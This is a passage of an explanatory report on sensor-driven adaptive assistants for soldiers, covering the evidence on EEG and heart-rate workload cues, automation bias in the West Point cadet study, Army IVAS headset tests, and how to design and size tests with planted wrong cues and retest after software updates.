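The longer the averaging period, the later the assistant reacts to changes in the soldier's fatigue or workload. Measures of heartbeat variation often use about two minutes of data, and sixteen cues could arrive in that time at a rate of eight a minute. *One size does not fit all* (2025) describes an aviation classifier that uses only 12 seconds of data, but using it to switch automation on is still only a proposal.

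The last step of the loop can mislead the software. Suppose the squad leader sprints across the street, her heart rate jumps, and the assistant hides half her marks. She stops behind a wall and her heart slows. The data now suggest that hiding the marks relieved an overload, when her heart slowed because she stopped running. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a conceptual paper from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl (2026) warns that repeated adaptation can reinforce a wrong interpretation in this way. Vogl also points out a problem with comparing people to their own recent average. If the software keeps updating that average, the squad leader's exhaustion after nineteen hours is gradually treated as normal.

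A loop can also switch back and forth. Hiding marks on the display lowers the soldier's workload, the lower reading brings the marks back, and the marks overload her again. Engineers usually prevent this with two thresholds. The assistant might simplify the display when a workload score passes 80 and restore it only when the score has stayed below 60 for a minute. The drawback is that the display stays simplified for a while after she has recovered.

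### Earlier experiments with EEG

Bailey and colleagues tested whether the EEG had picked good moments to switch by giving a second group of students the same switches at the same times, regardless of their own brain activity. The two groups performed about equally well. With only 40 students spread over eight combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Earlier studies of similar systems had found better tracking. Students prone to complacency did keep a better grasp of the situation when their own EEG controlled the switching.

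An alternative is to let people ask for help. In a second experiment, students pressed a button to get ten seconds of automatic tracking. They did worse on a separate resource-management task, and reported a higher workload, than students who received the same help without asking. Deciding when to ask for help adds work, so a help button is not enough on its own for a squad leader under fire.

Aviation Today's *Empathetic Avionics The Pilot as an Avionics System* (2005) describes a Navy experiment closer to combat, in which up to eight people wore EEG, heart and eye-movement sensors while they hunted tanks and avoided missiles in simulated attack missions. The aids included releasing chaff to confuse radar and slewing to the target, and the pilot had to approve each one. The researchers hoped to improve targeting by half and halve friendly fire, but the experiment was unfinished when the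 article appeared. Because they deployed the aids at random, the trial could show whether the aids were useful but not whether the sensor readings could be used to time them well.

Later work moved to air traffic control. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) used EEG measures of mental workload to trigger automation in a realistic control task. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) combined EEG and eye tracking to adjust the automation when controllers' attention lapsed because the system was doing most of the work. A soldier could need either kind of adjustment in one patrol. She may need more to do after four quiet hours on watch, and she needs less a minute into an ambush. An assistant that mistook one condition for the other could add to her workload in the ambush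 or leave her with even less to do on watch.

### Exertion, heat and fear

All of these experiments involved people whose physical effort was small. An infantry soldier carries a heavy load, often in the heat, and is sometimes afraid. Suppose that the squad leader's heart beats 160 times a minute as she reaches the wall, and that the causes simply add up:

$$160 = \underbrace{70}_{\text{rest}} + \underbrace{60}_{\text{running}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{heat}} + \underbrace{15}_{\text{fear}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{mental work}}$$

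The numbers are invented, and real causes interact, but the sensor measures only the total of 160. A motion sensor could help the software estimate the part due to running, but an error of ten beats in that estimate would be twice the size of the part it is meant to detect. The part due to fear is even harder to estimate because she may be afraid without moving. If she spots the rifleman in the doorway and her heart races, the assistant could classify her as overloaded and change her display when she most needs it to stay the same.

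*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (2026) reports that heart rate rises almost linearly with physical effort, while its relation to mental effort is unclear. In *Toward Wearable MagnetoCardioGraphy (MCG) for Cognitive Workload Monitoring*, Kaiss, Yang and Kiourti (2025) acknowledge that physical activity might explain their earlier result, in which a heart sensor seemed to distinguish high from low workload.

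*Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* (Dias, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent test with military people outside a laboratory. In the study, 72 US Air Force clinicians wore chest straps while treating simulated casualties in a mock evacuation aircraft on the ground. The sensors worked well and the clinicians found them comfortable. Median heart rate rose from 81 beats a minute at rest to 104 during the simulations. It was also about 20 beats above rest in a seated phase, so standing up does not explain the whole increase.

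Heart rate tracked several measures of how much the clinicians moved, but not how demanding they said the work was. Only one measure of variation between heartbeats was related to reported workload, and that relation was modest and appeared only after the researchers adjusted for each person's resting level. Heart rate rose by 32 per cent in clinicians with formal training in air transport and by 19 per cent in the others, so an assistant that looked for large rises would have flagged the trained clinicians first, even though they did not report a significantly different workload.

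Results from pilots are no more encouraging. The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026) describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in which brain, heart and skin measures explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in how hard the pilots felt they were working.

Other sensors also respond to things besides mental load. Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026), in *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, reviewed 37 sources and found no measure that was both specific to mental load and practical in the field. Light changes pupil size, and heat and emotion change how well the skin conducts electricity. EEG has the most direct link to mental work, particularly through stronger theta waves at the front of the head, but movement spoils the recording. Brain activity may also decline at very high workload,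 so a reading could fall just as a soldier reaches her limit.

A rise in the same theta rhythm can mean different things. At the front of the head, it suggests harder mental work, but in the engagement score above, which used electrodes further back, it counts as less engagement. Explosions may also affect theta. *Real-Time Brain Health Monitoring During Blast Overpressure Using EEG Integrated Hearing Protection*, an abstract by Howell-Munson, Piper and colleagues from the headphone company Neurable, reports that theta rose after people were exposed to blasts and peaked 10 to 15 minutes later. If an assistant interpreted this rise as a heavy workload, it might simplify the display when the soldier needed a medic.

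Body sensors do better when they predict a definite event with a known remedy. According to *Real-time monitoring of military health and readiness* (2025), software using heart rate and movement predicted heat stroke 33 to 69 minutes before collapse. The remedy is to stop and cool the person down, regardless of her mental state. Vogl similarly suggests that designers could predict an operational failure directly when the evidence does not support identifying a mental state. The squad leader's assistant could track how quickly she answers the radio and how often she raises her optic before accepting a cue. Other factors also affect these measures, but the measures are much more closely related to the ability that matters here and may not require electrodes.

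### What the military projects do

The Army Research Laboratory aimed to develop AI that adapts to changes in a soldier's state as they happen, according to *The Army's Newest Technology Is the Human Brain*, an undated article from around 2020 by AFCEA, the military communications and electronics association. Jean Vettel, a senior scientist at the laboratory, gave the example of signals suggesting that a soldier is confused and needs clarification. In the near term, the AI would give the soldier information for a key decision. Later, it would take over parts of the mission, such as locking down a building after identifying a terrorist inside. These were research aims, and the article describes no working device.

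Vettel accepts that any single signal is ambiguous but expects several together to resolve the ambiguity. That works only if their errors have different causes. A sprint raises the soldier's heart rate, makes her sweat and shakes the electrodes, so the readings from three sensors may agree just because she is running.

Two companies with current military funding are working on ways to measure the soldier's state. One of them, Aware, makes hearing protection from a scan of each soldier's ear canal. Biggs (2026), in *Biometric wearables company Aware gets $7.5 million program increase*, reports that the Army money is helping to get these custom earpieces to units. Aware has also announced an in-ear EEG monitor with dry electrodes and hopes its readings will inform fatigue management. The funded product is therefore mainly hearing protection, and nothing announced so far would let a signal from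 the ear change what an assistant does.

SBIR's *PRISM (Persistent Readiness Insight & Sensing for Mission optimization)* (2025), the federal record of Neurable's small-business research award, lists $1,200,553 from the Air Force for work from June 2025 to February 2027. Neurable is to develop software that estimates attention, stress, mental load and fatigue from brain activity, using EEG sensors in headphones and military hearing protection. The software would collect data on and off duty and give feedback to both the soldier and the commander, which raises questions about responsibility and privacy that command should settle.

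Sternstein reports, in an article that Marine Corps Times also carried, that the study will compare brain activity with performance, for instance on memory tasks with and without sleep loss. Neurable's consumer headphones already suggest a "Brain Break" when attention seems to flag. The wearer can ignore the suggestion, and it doesn't change an assistant's cues or authority. Neurable's sensors, like Aware's, monitor the person, though an assistant could later use their output to adapt.

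### A screen that responds to gaze

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested software that used gaze to decide when to alert its user. They recruited 25 students, most of them in military training. Each sat in a mock command centre with three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen table, supervising three simulated drones that searched for missiles threatening a convoy. An eye tracker recorded where the student looked on the main map. If the student missed an important change for three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, the software displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. It added nothing when the student was already looking in the right place.

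Each student did one mission with this help and one without, in varying order. Half of the score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35 per cent on speed and 15 per cent on reporting late strikes. Students scored higher with the help. If the help had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time.

The gain appeared only among students who did the unaided mission first. That looks damaging, but practice could explain it. Let *b* be the benefit of the help and *p* the benefit of having done one mission already. Then

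$$\text{gain when unaided came first} = b + p$$

$$\text{gain when aided came first} = b - p$$

If *b* and *p* are about equal, the first gain is large and the second is close to zero, which is roughly what the researchers found. On this reading, the help had about the same effect as one extra practice mission. Alternatively, the help may work only for people who already know the task. This experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

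The help did not significantly change how quickly students made their first decision after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with help and 11 without, and for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with help and 4 without. The researchers excluded two students' aided missions because they could not calibrate the eye tracker, even though the students used a fixed screen. Calibration would presumably be harder for a soldier whose glasses slip as she runs.

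This system is more convincing than most because it infers little. It checks whether the commander has looked at an event and does not try to diagnose overload or fatigue. However, people can look at something without taking it in. A more important limitation is that the simulation gave the software exact data on what had happened, so its warnings did not depend on interpreting camera images. The experiment therefore does not show whether an overloaded commander would notice a false warning.

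### Three ways to lighten the load

An assistant can adapt by reducing clutter, slowing the flow of cues or taking over decisions. These adaptations differ in how much the wearer has to check afterwards.

| Change | What the wearer gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce clutter | A clearer view of the street | She takes a hidden item to be absent |
| Slow the flow of cues | More time for each check | An urgent cue waits or never appears |
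| Transfer authority | Fewer decisions | The assistant acts on an error that nobody has checked |

Reducing clutter is the safest choice if the assistant removes things like route names and old messages. It should keep showing nearby friendly positions, because hiding one could lead the soldier to fire on her own side. A small, permanent sign should show that the display is incomplete.

If the assistant slows the flow of cues, the delayed ones can build up faster than the soldier can check them. Suppose that eight arrive each minute and fatigue has lengthened her check from 10 seconds to 15. With 20 seconds a minute to spare, she can check four cues in three minutes. Meanwhile, another 20 build up, and she would need 15 minutes to clear them even if no more arrived. By then the man on the roof may have finished his repair and gone home. The assistant would therefore be choosing which cues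 to drop, probably using the same scores that produced the wrong label. The plain outlines suggested earlier would keep the remaining people in view, but urgent warnings would still have to come through at once.

Some proposals instead strengthen the cues. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (2026) uses drone surveillance as an example and suggests enhancing the cues when a person seems to be missing targets. That could help someone watching a screen, but on the street, a brighter mark on the roof might also draw the squad leader's eyes further from the unmarked rifleman.

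Transferring authority to the assistant saves the soldier the most work, and the case for it is serious. Vettel told AFCEA that the human is the final arbiter at present, but that the AI might be better suited to the role when a soldier has crossed several time zones and faces a threat. Tired people do make worse decisions, so requiring a human to decide does not ensure a good decision.

But the assistant is no more accurate when the soldier is tired. The thermal camera still has six pixels to tell a pipe from a rifle. Suppose a rested soldier catches 90 of every 100 wrong labels and an exhausted one catches 60. Exhaustion lets 30 more errors through, and removing her check lets through another 60. Handing the decision to the assistant would also prevent a tired soldier from rejecting correct proposals. That benefit strengthens the earlier case for automating casualty alerts and defences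 against rockets, but it does not outweigh the extra errors when the proposal is to fire at a person.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites a combined analysis of earlier studies on automation in general, which found that more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation failed. If an assistant took over tasks because a squad leader was exhausted and then failed, the leader would have to take them back while still exhausted.

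There is less direct evidence about how workload affects checking. In the virtual-reality drone study by Baker and colleagues, civilians in the dark condition answered correctly only 43.5 per cent of the time on average when the AI was wrong. The published analysis focuses on that condition and does not show how much better they did in daylight. Darkness also made the objects harder to see, which would make people depend on the AI even if they had attention to spare.

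When a soldier is too tired to judge targets, it is usually better to hand the decision to another person than to the assistant. The squad leader's deputy may have slept and can look at a possible target from a different angle. If nobody is fit to decide, the squad can hold fire and stay behind cover unless it is under attack.

### Tests for a safe design

The wearer must be able to see that the mode has changed. In the study by Jei and colleagues, 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues, which the researchers took as a sign that the help was unobtrusive. That may be acceptable when software only adds true warnings, but it would be dangerous if the assistant had removed marks, because the squad leader might see an empty display and assume the street was empty too. During an exercise, an instructor can stop soldiers without notice and ask what their displays are hiding.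 If they cannot answer, the design has failed, even if they like it.

She must also be able to reverse the change with one simple action while moving and wearing gloves. The assistant must then keep her choice for a set time instead of switching back at the next high reading. Vogl argues that designers should specify in advance when an adaptation starts, how long it lasts, when it ends and how the person overrides it. Designers also need a rule for lost signals. If an electrode comes loose, the assistant should report that it has stopped monitoring her, because missing data are not evidence that she is well.

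The assistant must never give a soldier more automated targeting because she is tired. A high fatigue reading should only be able to leave the engagement setting unchanged or make it stricter, for example by requiring a second soldier to confirm. Testers can check this by feeding the assistant sensor recordings from exhausted people and deliberately extreme signals, then confirming that no combination loosens the setting. A defence against incoming drones can still switch on automatically, provided it is triggered by a detected drone rather than by the soldier's heart rate.

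Finally, testers should find out what the sensors are responding to. They can have soldiers climb stairs in full kit while doing an easy task, then sit still and do a hard one. If the assistant simplifies the display only on the stairs, it is measuring exertion rather than mental workload. Testers can also repeat the old comparison from the EEG experiments by giving one group of soldiers changes based on their own signals and another group the same changes at the same times. If both groups perform equally well in a large enough trial, the sensors don't help enough to justify putting them on the helmet.

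## Testing for automation bias before and after fielding

An assistant that follows all the design advice so far can still fail, because soldiers may believe its wrong labels. To find out whether they do, testers have to give soldiers some wrong labels and count how often they accept them. Testers should do this before a unit takes the assistant on operations and repeat it afterwards, since both the software and the soldiers' habits change.

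### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants used wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five untimed practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Five were fairly easy. The other five were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

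After each first answer, people received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", except in about one trial in nine, when they received none. They also read that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. After receiving advice, people could keep or change their answer.

On the easy pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended in 3.9 per cent of the counted trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. If the two groups were alike, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. But both percentages are misleadingly low because of the denominator the researchers used.

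The cadets completed 2,360 trials and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them. Half of the pictures were easy, which gives roughly 520 easy trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The AI should have been wrong in about half of those. The denominator for cadets is 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
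|---|---|---|
| Counted trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong AI advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Share of those trials (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Share predicted by the regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues fitted the regression in the last row only to trials with wrong advice, adjusting for participants' age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. These are the figures to use when planning a test, because they describe what people did when the AI's advice was wrong.

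The two groups also appeared to reject correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of the counted trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. For cadets that is 229 trials. If the AI was right in only about 258, they would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. The count probably includes everyone who did not switch answers, even cadets who had no reason to switch because they were already right and the AI agreed.

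A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as they were on the practice pictures. Correct advice would then have contradicted them in about 59 trials. They would have switched in about 29 of those and kept their wrong answer in the other 30, a rejection rate of about half. The same calculation for civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, gives a rejection rate of about 80 per cent. These estimates are sensitive to first-answer accuracy. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 70 per cent, their rejection rate would rise to about 62 per cent. Still, the paper's conclusion that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms rests on a count that mostly reflects agreement with the advice.

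Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

### What the result means for soldiers

The practice scores suggest one reason why cadets resisted wrong advice better. Civilians chose the right one of two answers only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Practice scores made no clear difference in the regression, but two opposing effects may have cancelled out. Skilled people were more likely to start with a right answer, so wrong advice had more chances to mislead them, but they also had more reason to trust their own judgement.

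Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may have helped, but they do not claim to have shown it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, whereas the cadets answered in May 2025. The researchers argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but attitudes to AI advice could easily have changed in three years.

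Cadets and civilians scored almost the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Testing a soldier-worn assistant with only a trust questionnaire could miss such a difference.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of trials compared with 4.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable for the cadets to believe the description, but the advice that came with it was no more accurate, because the researchers had also randomised the advice. A company that tells soldiers its assistant is thoroughly tested may therefore increase their reliance on it whether or not the claim is true.

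The experiment left out much of what would make a soldier over-rely on a worn assistant. The cadets sat at a screen for about 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger. They were future officers, while sergeants usually lead infantry squads. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The design could not detect omission errors, because the cadets never had to notice something the AI had failed to mention.

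The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a useful assistant would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. Every cadet answered before seeing the advice, which is the safeguard suggested earlier for the squad leader. Soldiers whose glasses show the label first may follow wrong advice more than 8.3 per cent of the time.

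### A test for a worn device

A better test would take place in a training village, with role players carrying rifles, pipes, phones and shopping. Each soldier walks the same kinds of street with the assistant on and with it off. The walks without it provide an unaided baseline, which is essential because people make mistakes without any software. If a soldier misses an unmarked rifleman, the assistant is to blame only to the extent that soldiers miss fewer such riflemen without it:

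$$\text{errors added by the assistant} = \text{error rate with it} - \text{error rate without it}$$

Half the soldiers should do the first walk with the assistant and half without it. Otherwise, the effect of practice could be mistaken for a benefit or a fault of the assistant.

Testers plant wrong cues, such as the label "armed" on a role player carrying a pipe. They use the same software that draws the real labels, so that the false ones match them in appearance and timing. The mistakes have to be ones the assistant really makes, because a soldier who dismisses an "armed" label on a dustbin might still believe one on a man with a pipe. Testers can choose plausible mistakes from recordings of earlier trials, and they should keep the list from any of the manufacturer's staff who are present.

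Testers also plant unmarked threats by suppressing the mark on a role player who has a rifle. Some of these role players should appear on an otherwise unmarked street, and others while a mark draws attention elsewhere, such as a rifleman in a doorway while the squad leader studies a marked roof. Testers record whether the soldier reports the person and how long that takes.

The workload in these tests has to resemble that of a real patrol. Soldiers should carry full kit, answer the radio, lead other people and receive as many cues a minute as the assistant would produce in a busy town. Some walks should take place at dusk after a night with little sleep. Testers should also repeat the walks after the soldiers have used the assistant for a week and found it nearly always right, because over-reliance takes time to develop and a half-hour demonstration mostly measures how people treat an unfamiliar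 device.

Finally, testers calculate a separate rate for each kind of error.

| Person in the street | What the soldier does wrong | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, labelled "armed" | Treats the person as armed (commission error) | All wrong labels |
| Armed, not marked | Fails to report the person in time (omission error) | All unmarked armed people |
| Armed, correctly labelled | Treats the person as unarmed (rejects correct advice) | All correct labels |
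| Unarmed, not marked | Treats the person as armed (ordinary mistake) | All unmarked unarmed people |

The third row avoids the problem with the West Point count only if the baseline measures how often soldiers misjudge the same armed people without a label. A soldier who fails to see the rifle with or without the label has not rejected the label because it came from software.

A hypothetical example shows why testers should not combine these rates into one score. In the earlier town of 1,000 people, 10 are armed, and the assistant correctly marks 9 of them but wrongly marks about 20 unarmed people. Suppose that unaided soldiers miss 25 per cent of the armed people and mistake 12 per cent of those 20 unarmed people for gunmen. With the assistant, they miss 5 per cent of the marked gunmen and 40 per cent of the unmarked ones, and they believe 30 per cent of the wrong labels. The number of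 missed gunmen falls from 2.5 to about 0.9, even though soldiers have become worse at noticing the unmarked ones, but the number of unarmed people mistaken for gunmen rises from 2.4 to 6.

Some commanders might accept that trade-off if the soldiers only take cover, but it would be very hard to accept if they shoot. Nobody could make that judgement from a test that reported only total errors or only the number of gunmen found.

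Soldiers firing laser training weapons at role players know that nobody will die, so they may fire too freely. Ending the mission whenever a soldier shoots someone playing a civilian would give them some reason to be careful. Testers should tell soldiers beforehand that the assistant makes mistakes, but not how many or when. They must never plant a wrong label when a soldier has live ammunition and the label could be applied to a real person.

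### How many wrong cues a test needs

The number that matters is how many wrong cues soldiers see. To detect a difference between two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For the rates in the West Point regression,

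$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.076+0.149)}{0.099^2} \approx 180$$

A team testing whether a new label design reduced commission errors from 18.2 to 8.3 per cent would need about 180 wrong cues for each design. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 12 versus 8.3 per cent, would take about 1,040 for each design.

This assumes that trials are independent, which they are not when the same soldier contributes several. Someone who believes one wrong label is more likely to believe the next. If each soldier sees *m* wrong cues and *c* is the correlation between answers from the same soldier, testers have to multiply the total by

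$$1+(m-1)c$$

If each soldier gets three wrong cues and the correlation is 0.2, which is only a guess, the number of trials needed per group rises from 180 to 252. That requires 84 soldiers in each group, or most of an infantry company.

Testers cannot use fewer soldiers by making the assistant wrong more often, because soldiers who see many errors start checking its cues. A soldier has to receive 30 cues to see three wrong ones if 10 per cent are wrong, and 150 if 2 per cent are wrong. A soldier's response to the first error after a long run of correct cues is probably the most informative, and each soldier can provide only one such response.

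Small trials can also look reassuring without proving much. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Rivet's founder planned trials with at least a dozen sets. If twelve soldiers each saw three wrong cues and believed none of them, the true rate of believing wrong cues could still be about 8 per cent, the rate the regression predicts for the cadets. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, a team needs about 300 wrong cues, with none of them believed.

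Whether 1 per cent or 8 per cent is acceptable depends on the action that follows. The approving officer should write the limit down before the test, because 8 per cent is easy to justify once the result is in and the contract is pending.

### What the Army measured on its headsets

The Army's largest published test of a soldier-worn display came close to a suitable design for testing automation bias. In May and June 2022, soldiers at Fort Bragg tried version 1.0 of IVAS, the headset that the Army later abandoned. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company completed two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with and without the headset.

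The company was more successful with its existing equipment. On the range where soldiers moved in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain or tunnel vision. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80 per cent of those with discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours. Soldiers also complained that they could not distinguish friend from foe.

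Neither account mentions a measure of reliance on wrong information. The Army restricted circulation of the full 79-page report, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains one. There was less reason to measure such reliance then, because IVAS offered soldiers fewer conclusions to over-rely on than its successors will. DOT&E describes the headset as having sensors, a compass and a shared map, and mentions no software that labels people as armed. Soldiers could still have trusted a wrong position on the map.

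The 2022 measures would be a poor guide to a device that does label people. On a range where every target is an enemy, a soldier who fires at whatever the assistant marks gets a perfect score and an excellent time, and checking each target would only slow the soldier down. Automation bias would therefore look like good performance unless the range also had wrongly labeled unarmed figures and unlabeled armed ones. Adding both to the Fort Bragg design would have made it a test of reliance, because it already compared the same company with and without the device.

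The following year, DOT&E concluded that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the version tested did not represent the one the Army would produce. A smaller test followed in August 2024, when two infantry squads tried version 1.2 in Washington state. DOT&E lists three purposes for that test: to check whether the headset fitted soldiers' weapons better, whether its night sensors met their requirements, and whether its network could support robots. Even if each of the roughly 18 soldiers had seen three wrong cues, there would have been only about 54 trials. The full operational assessment due next never happened.

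Auditors have sensibly pressed the Army to listen to soldiers more, but doing so would not reveal automation bias. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended clear measures of user acceptance before the next round of tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) criticises the programme for not acting on users' complaints and for producing version 1.1 without any operational test. However, a soldier who accepts every label, right or wrong, may be very happy with the assistant. High user acceptance is necessary for a device worn for days, but when it rises suddenly, testers should check how many wrong labels soldiers are accepting.

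"Reliability" can also mislead here. Army officials told Task & Purpose that the first 10,000 headsets' operational reliability was "not acceptable", and that the Army had already bought them when it decided not to field them. Operational reliability concerns how often equipment fails, so a headset could run for a month without a fault and still label every man with a pipe as armed.

The Department of Defense now has test guidance written for AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that developers use to find faults. Both came too late for the trial at Fort Bragg, but Soldier Borne Mission Command can use them from the start.

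So far, the public evidence on the new devices consists mainly of feedback. Quay Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril is using the Rangers' comments on its first sets to improve the design. That is a reasonable way to fix a controller, but it doesn't show how often the Rangers believed a wrong mark. GAO reports that the new contractor will also assess 400 of the old version 1.2 headsets with Army brigades to inform the new design. A company has an interest in the outcome of such trials, so an independent team should plant the wrong cues and hold the data.

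The early-2027 tests of Anduril's 170 redesigned sets could supply 510 trials if each wearer received three wrong cues, enough for a useful comparison of two label designs. DOT&E says its future annual reports will cover the programme. A House subcommittee has proposed a briefing and a GAO report on how the Army is buying the system, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program*. Anyone preparing those reviews could ask for one table of the four error rates.

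### Assistants that respond to bio-signals

The experiments described earlier do not show whether an assistant that responds to the wearer's body increases or reduces automation bias, though two come close. In the British virtual-reality study, the AI was sometimes wrong, but the researchers analysed the EEG afterwards, so it did not affect what the volunteers saw. In the mock command centre, gaze controlled the help, but there were no false warnings, so the experiment could not test whether people would believe them.

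A proper test would combine the two, using an assistant that changes its cues in response to bio-signals and is sometimes wrong. It would include the two matched groups from the earlier EEG experiments and a third group with a fixed display. Testers would compare commission and omission errors across the groups. With 180 wrong cues per group, the test would need 540 wrong-cue trials, and more if each soldier contributes several.

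Testers should also deliberately make the assistant misread the wearer, for instance by having it hide marks after a sprint, and count the threats that soldiers then miss. A test using only accurate readings would never produce those omission errors.

### How an update undoes a test

A test result applies only to the software version the soldiers used. In a May 2025 press release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military*, the companies said that updates that once took 180 days "now reach the field in under 18 hours". This is a company's claim about the IVAS headsets it had just taken over, and it covers how quickly an update arrives, not how often updates are released. If the new devices can be updated as quickly, the assistant could change within a day, whereas a test with 84 soldiers per group takes weeks to arrange.

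If the assistant starts to label umbrellas as rifles, a fast update can correct it without a six-month wait. Fast updates also help the assistant keep up when an enemy changes uniforms or weapons. But an update can change the errors soldiers make, even when it improves the software.

If developers lower the threshold for the label "armed", the assistant might mark 95 per cent of armed people instead of 90, but also 4 per cent of unarmed people instead of 2. In the town, the share of "armed" labels that are correct would then fall from about 31 per cent to 19. The display would look the same, so soldiers who had learned how far to trust the old labels would trust the new ones too much.

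A better update might cut false labels from 2 per cent of unarmed people to 0.2 per cent. About 82 per cent of labels would then be correct, and soldiers might well check them less. Even if the share of wrong labels they believed rose from 8.3 to 18.2 per cent, they would believe only about 0.4 wrong labels for every 1,000 people in view, down from 1.7. That reduction would justify the extra trust. The danger would then lie in armed people whom the assistant misses, because soldiers who trust the labels more may also search less. A team that retested only commission errors would overlook this danger and report a success.

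The hardest case is an update that changes which people the assistant gets wrong without changing the developers' overall accuracy figure. Sergeant Cole, in the earlier example, judged cues well, perhaps because he knew that the thermal camera was poor at long range. If an update fixes the long-range errors but makes the software worse with people in the rain, Cole will doubt correct labels at long range and believe wrong ones in the rain.

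Anduril already plans changes of this kind. Barnett told DefenseScoop that the company will add advanced software capabilities in 2027, and that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do much more on a soldier's body than the programme first planned. If those additions arrive after the early-2027 trials, the trials will have tested an older version of the assistant than the one soldiers use.

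### When to retest, report and withdraw

Nobody can run a full test with soldiers for every update, so the amount of testing should depend on what has changed. Developers can run each new version on stored recordings within hours and compare its labels with the correct ones, separately for each distance, lighting condition and object type. This shows how the software has changed but not how soldiers will respond. The triggers for further testing below are starting points for an approving authority to adapt.

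| What changes | Minimum test before soldiers use it |
|---|---|
| Radio, battery or map software | Replay recordings to confirm that the labels are the same |
| Recognition software or its threshold | Replay recordings; test soldiers if either error rate moves beyond the agreed margin, or if the errors move to new situations |
| The look, order or timing of cues | Test soldiers with planted errors |
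| What the assistant may do without asking | Full test, including its response to refusals and lost radio links |
| The sensor or display | Full test |
| The place or the enemy | Recalculate cue reliability; retest soldiers if it falls below the level in the original test |

Developers could immediately release updates that only remove a function, such as the label "armed", or restore an earlier version that has already passed testing. Both let developers respond to a fault within 18 hours without sending soldiers untested behaviour. Soldiers still need to know what has changed, or they will take a missing label to mean that nobody is armed. The display should show the software version, and every log entry should record it. Otherwise an investigator cannot tell which version of the assistant a soldier was using.

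Once the assistant is in use, soldiers should report any action taken on a wrong cue, any threat it failed to mark and any correct warning that someone ignored. They should also report near misses. If the squad leader raises her optic and finds that the "armed" man is holding a pipe, her report takes a few seconds and reveals the same software fault as a wrong shooting would. One button that saves the picture and the label would be enough, and she can add details later. She will stop pressing it if her reports mainly lead to questions about her own conduct.

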